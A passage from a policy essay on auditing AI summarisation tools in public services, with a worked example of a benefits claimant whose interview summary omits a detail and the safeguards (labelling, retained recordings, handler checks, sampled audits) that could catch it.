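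Software can do some of this work. In *One note in three*, the audit of three commercial scribes, AI reviewers flagged 13,678 possible errors in 565 notes, and 5,898 of those errors passed a filter for importance before further checks. An office that copied this method would need a way to handle the many false alarms and duplicates, and people would still have to look for omissions, which AI checkers often miss.

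The supplier of an AI tool should not be its only auditor. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that companies selling report-writing software to police may also sell them other technology, and could gain if reports left out that technology's failures. Stanley does not document a case of this, but the incentive is a good reason for someone other than the supplier to choose and check the sample.

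Audits of priority flags have to include the people the software did not flag. In the earlier example, staff reviewed 200 flagged referrals a month and never opened the other 800, of which 15 were urgent. If they checked 20 random unflagged referrals every month, they would expect to find four or five urgent ones in a year, with about a 1% chance of finding none. They could then estimate how many the software missed.

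But those checks take time from flagged cases, which are urgent far more often. Twenty flagged referrals contain 4.5 urgent cases on average, compared with 0.4 in twenty unflagged ones. Staff would therefore miss about four more urgent cases a month, or somewhat fewer if they skipped the lowest-ranked flagged referrals. The department should pay for extra hours instead of using some of its existing 200 reviews for the audit.

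Tracing errors after someone has signed a note would show which errors matter, according to the researchers who propose it for AI scribes. Journalists and claimants' groups can learn from public registers, such as the EU database, that a tool exists, but nobody can find the error in Marta's note by looking up the product.

### Duties that begin when someone relies on the text

The main objection to these safeguards is that most summaries are harmless and useful. If every summariser counted as high-risk, a tool that condensed two-page letters would need the same testing and documentation as one that scored claimants.

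One reply is that the heavier duties can begin when an organisation relies on the output against someone. A summary used only to remind a handler of a phone call would need little more than a label. If the office wanted to use it to refuse or reduce a benefit, the handler would have to open the source, and the claimant would get a chance to correct the summary. A supplier would not have to predict every later use. The organisation making the decision would bear most of the burden, and only when a mistake could deprive someone of money.

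This is better than putting every summariser in the high-risk class, but it can't rely entirely on duties that begin when someone reuses the text. The handler can't open a recording that the office has already deleted, and a tribunal won't know that the duty applies if nobody labelled the note. Labelling the text and keeping its source have to start when the software writes it, even though most of those records will never matter.

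### The benefits interview again

Six measures could be enough for Marta's office. It would label the note, keep the recording until any appeal is over, and limit the tool to transcribing and summarising. The handler would write a short judgement before opening the summary. Before any refusal, the handler would check the relevant passages in the transcript and send Marta the page for correction.

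After the interview, the handler writes "stairs on good days, then two days in bed". The summary leaves out the second half, and the handler has a fair chance of noticing. If the handler forgets to compare the two, there is another chance five weeks later, when a refusal is proposed and the handler has to look up what Marta said about stairs. Her next sentence is about the two days in bed. If the handler overlooks that as well, Marta can add the missing detail. An appeals officer would see from the label that software drafted the note, and could play the recording.

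The handler in this example does about twelve interviews a week. If the first judgement takes three minutes and a third of cases need another fifteen minutes of checks before a refusal, the extra work comes to a little over an hour and a half a week. The office would also need to audit a sample of its summaries to find out whether handlers do these steps or only record that they did.

These measures protect only what Marta managed to say. If the handler had asked whether she could climb the stairs and moved on as soon as she said yes, the recording, transcript and summary would all have matched, but they would have lacked anything she might have added.
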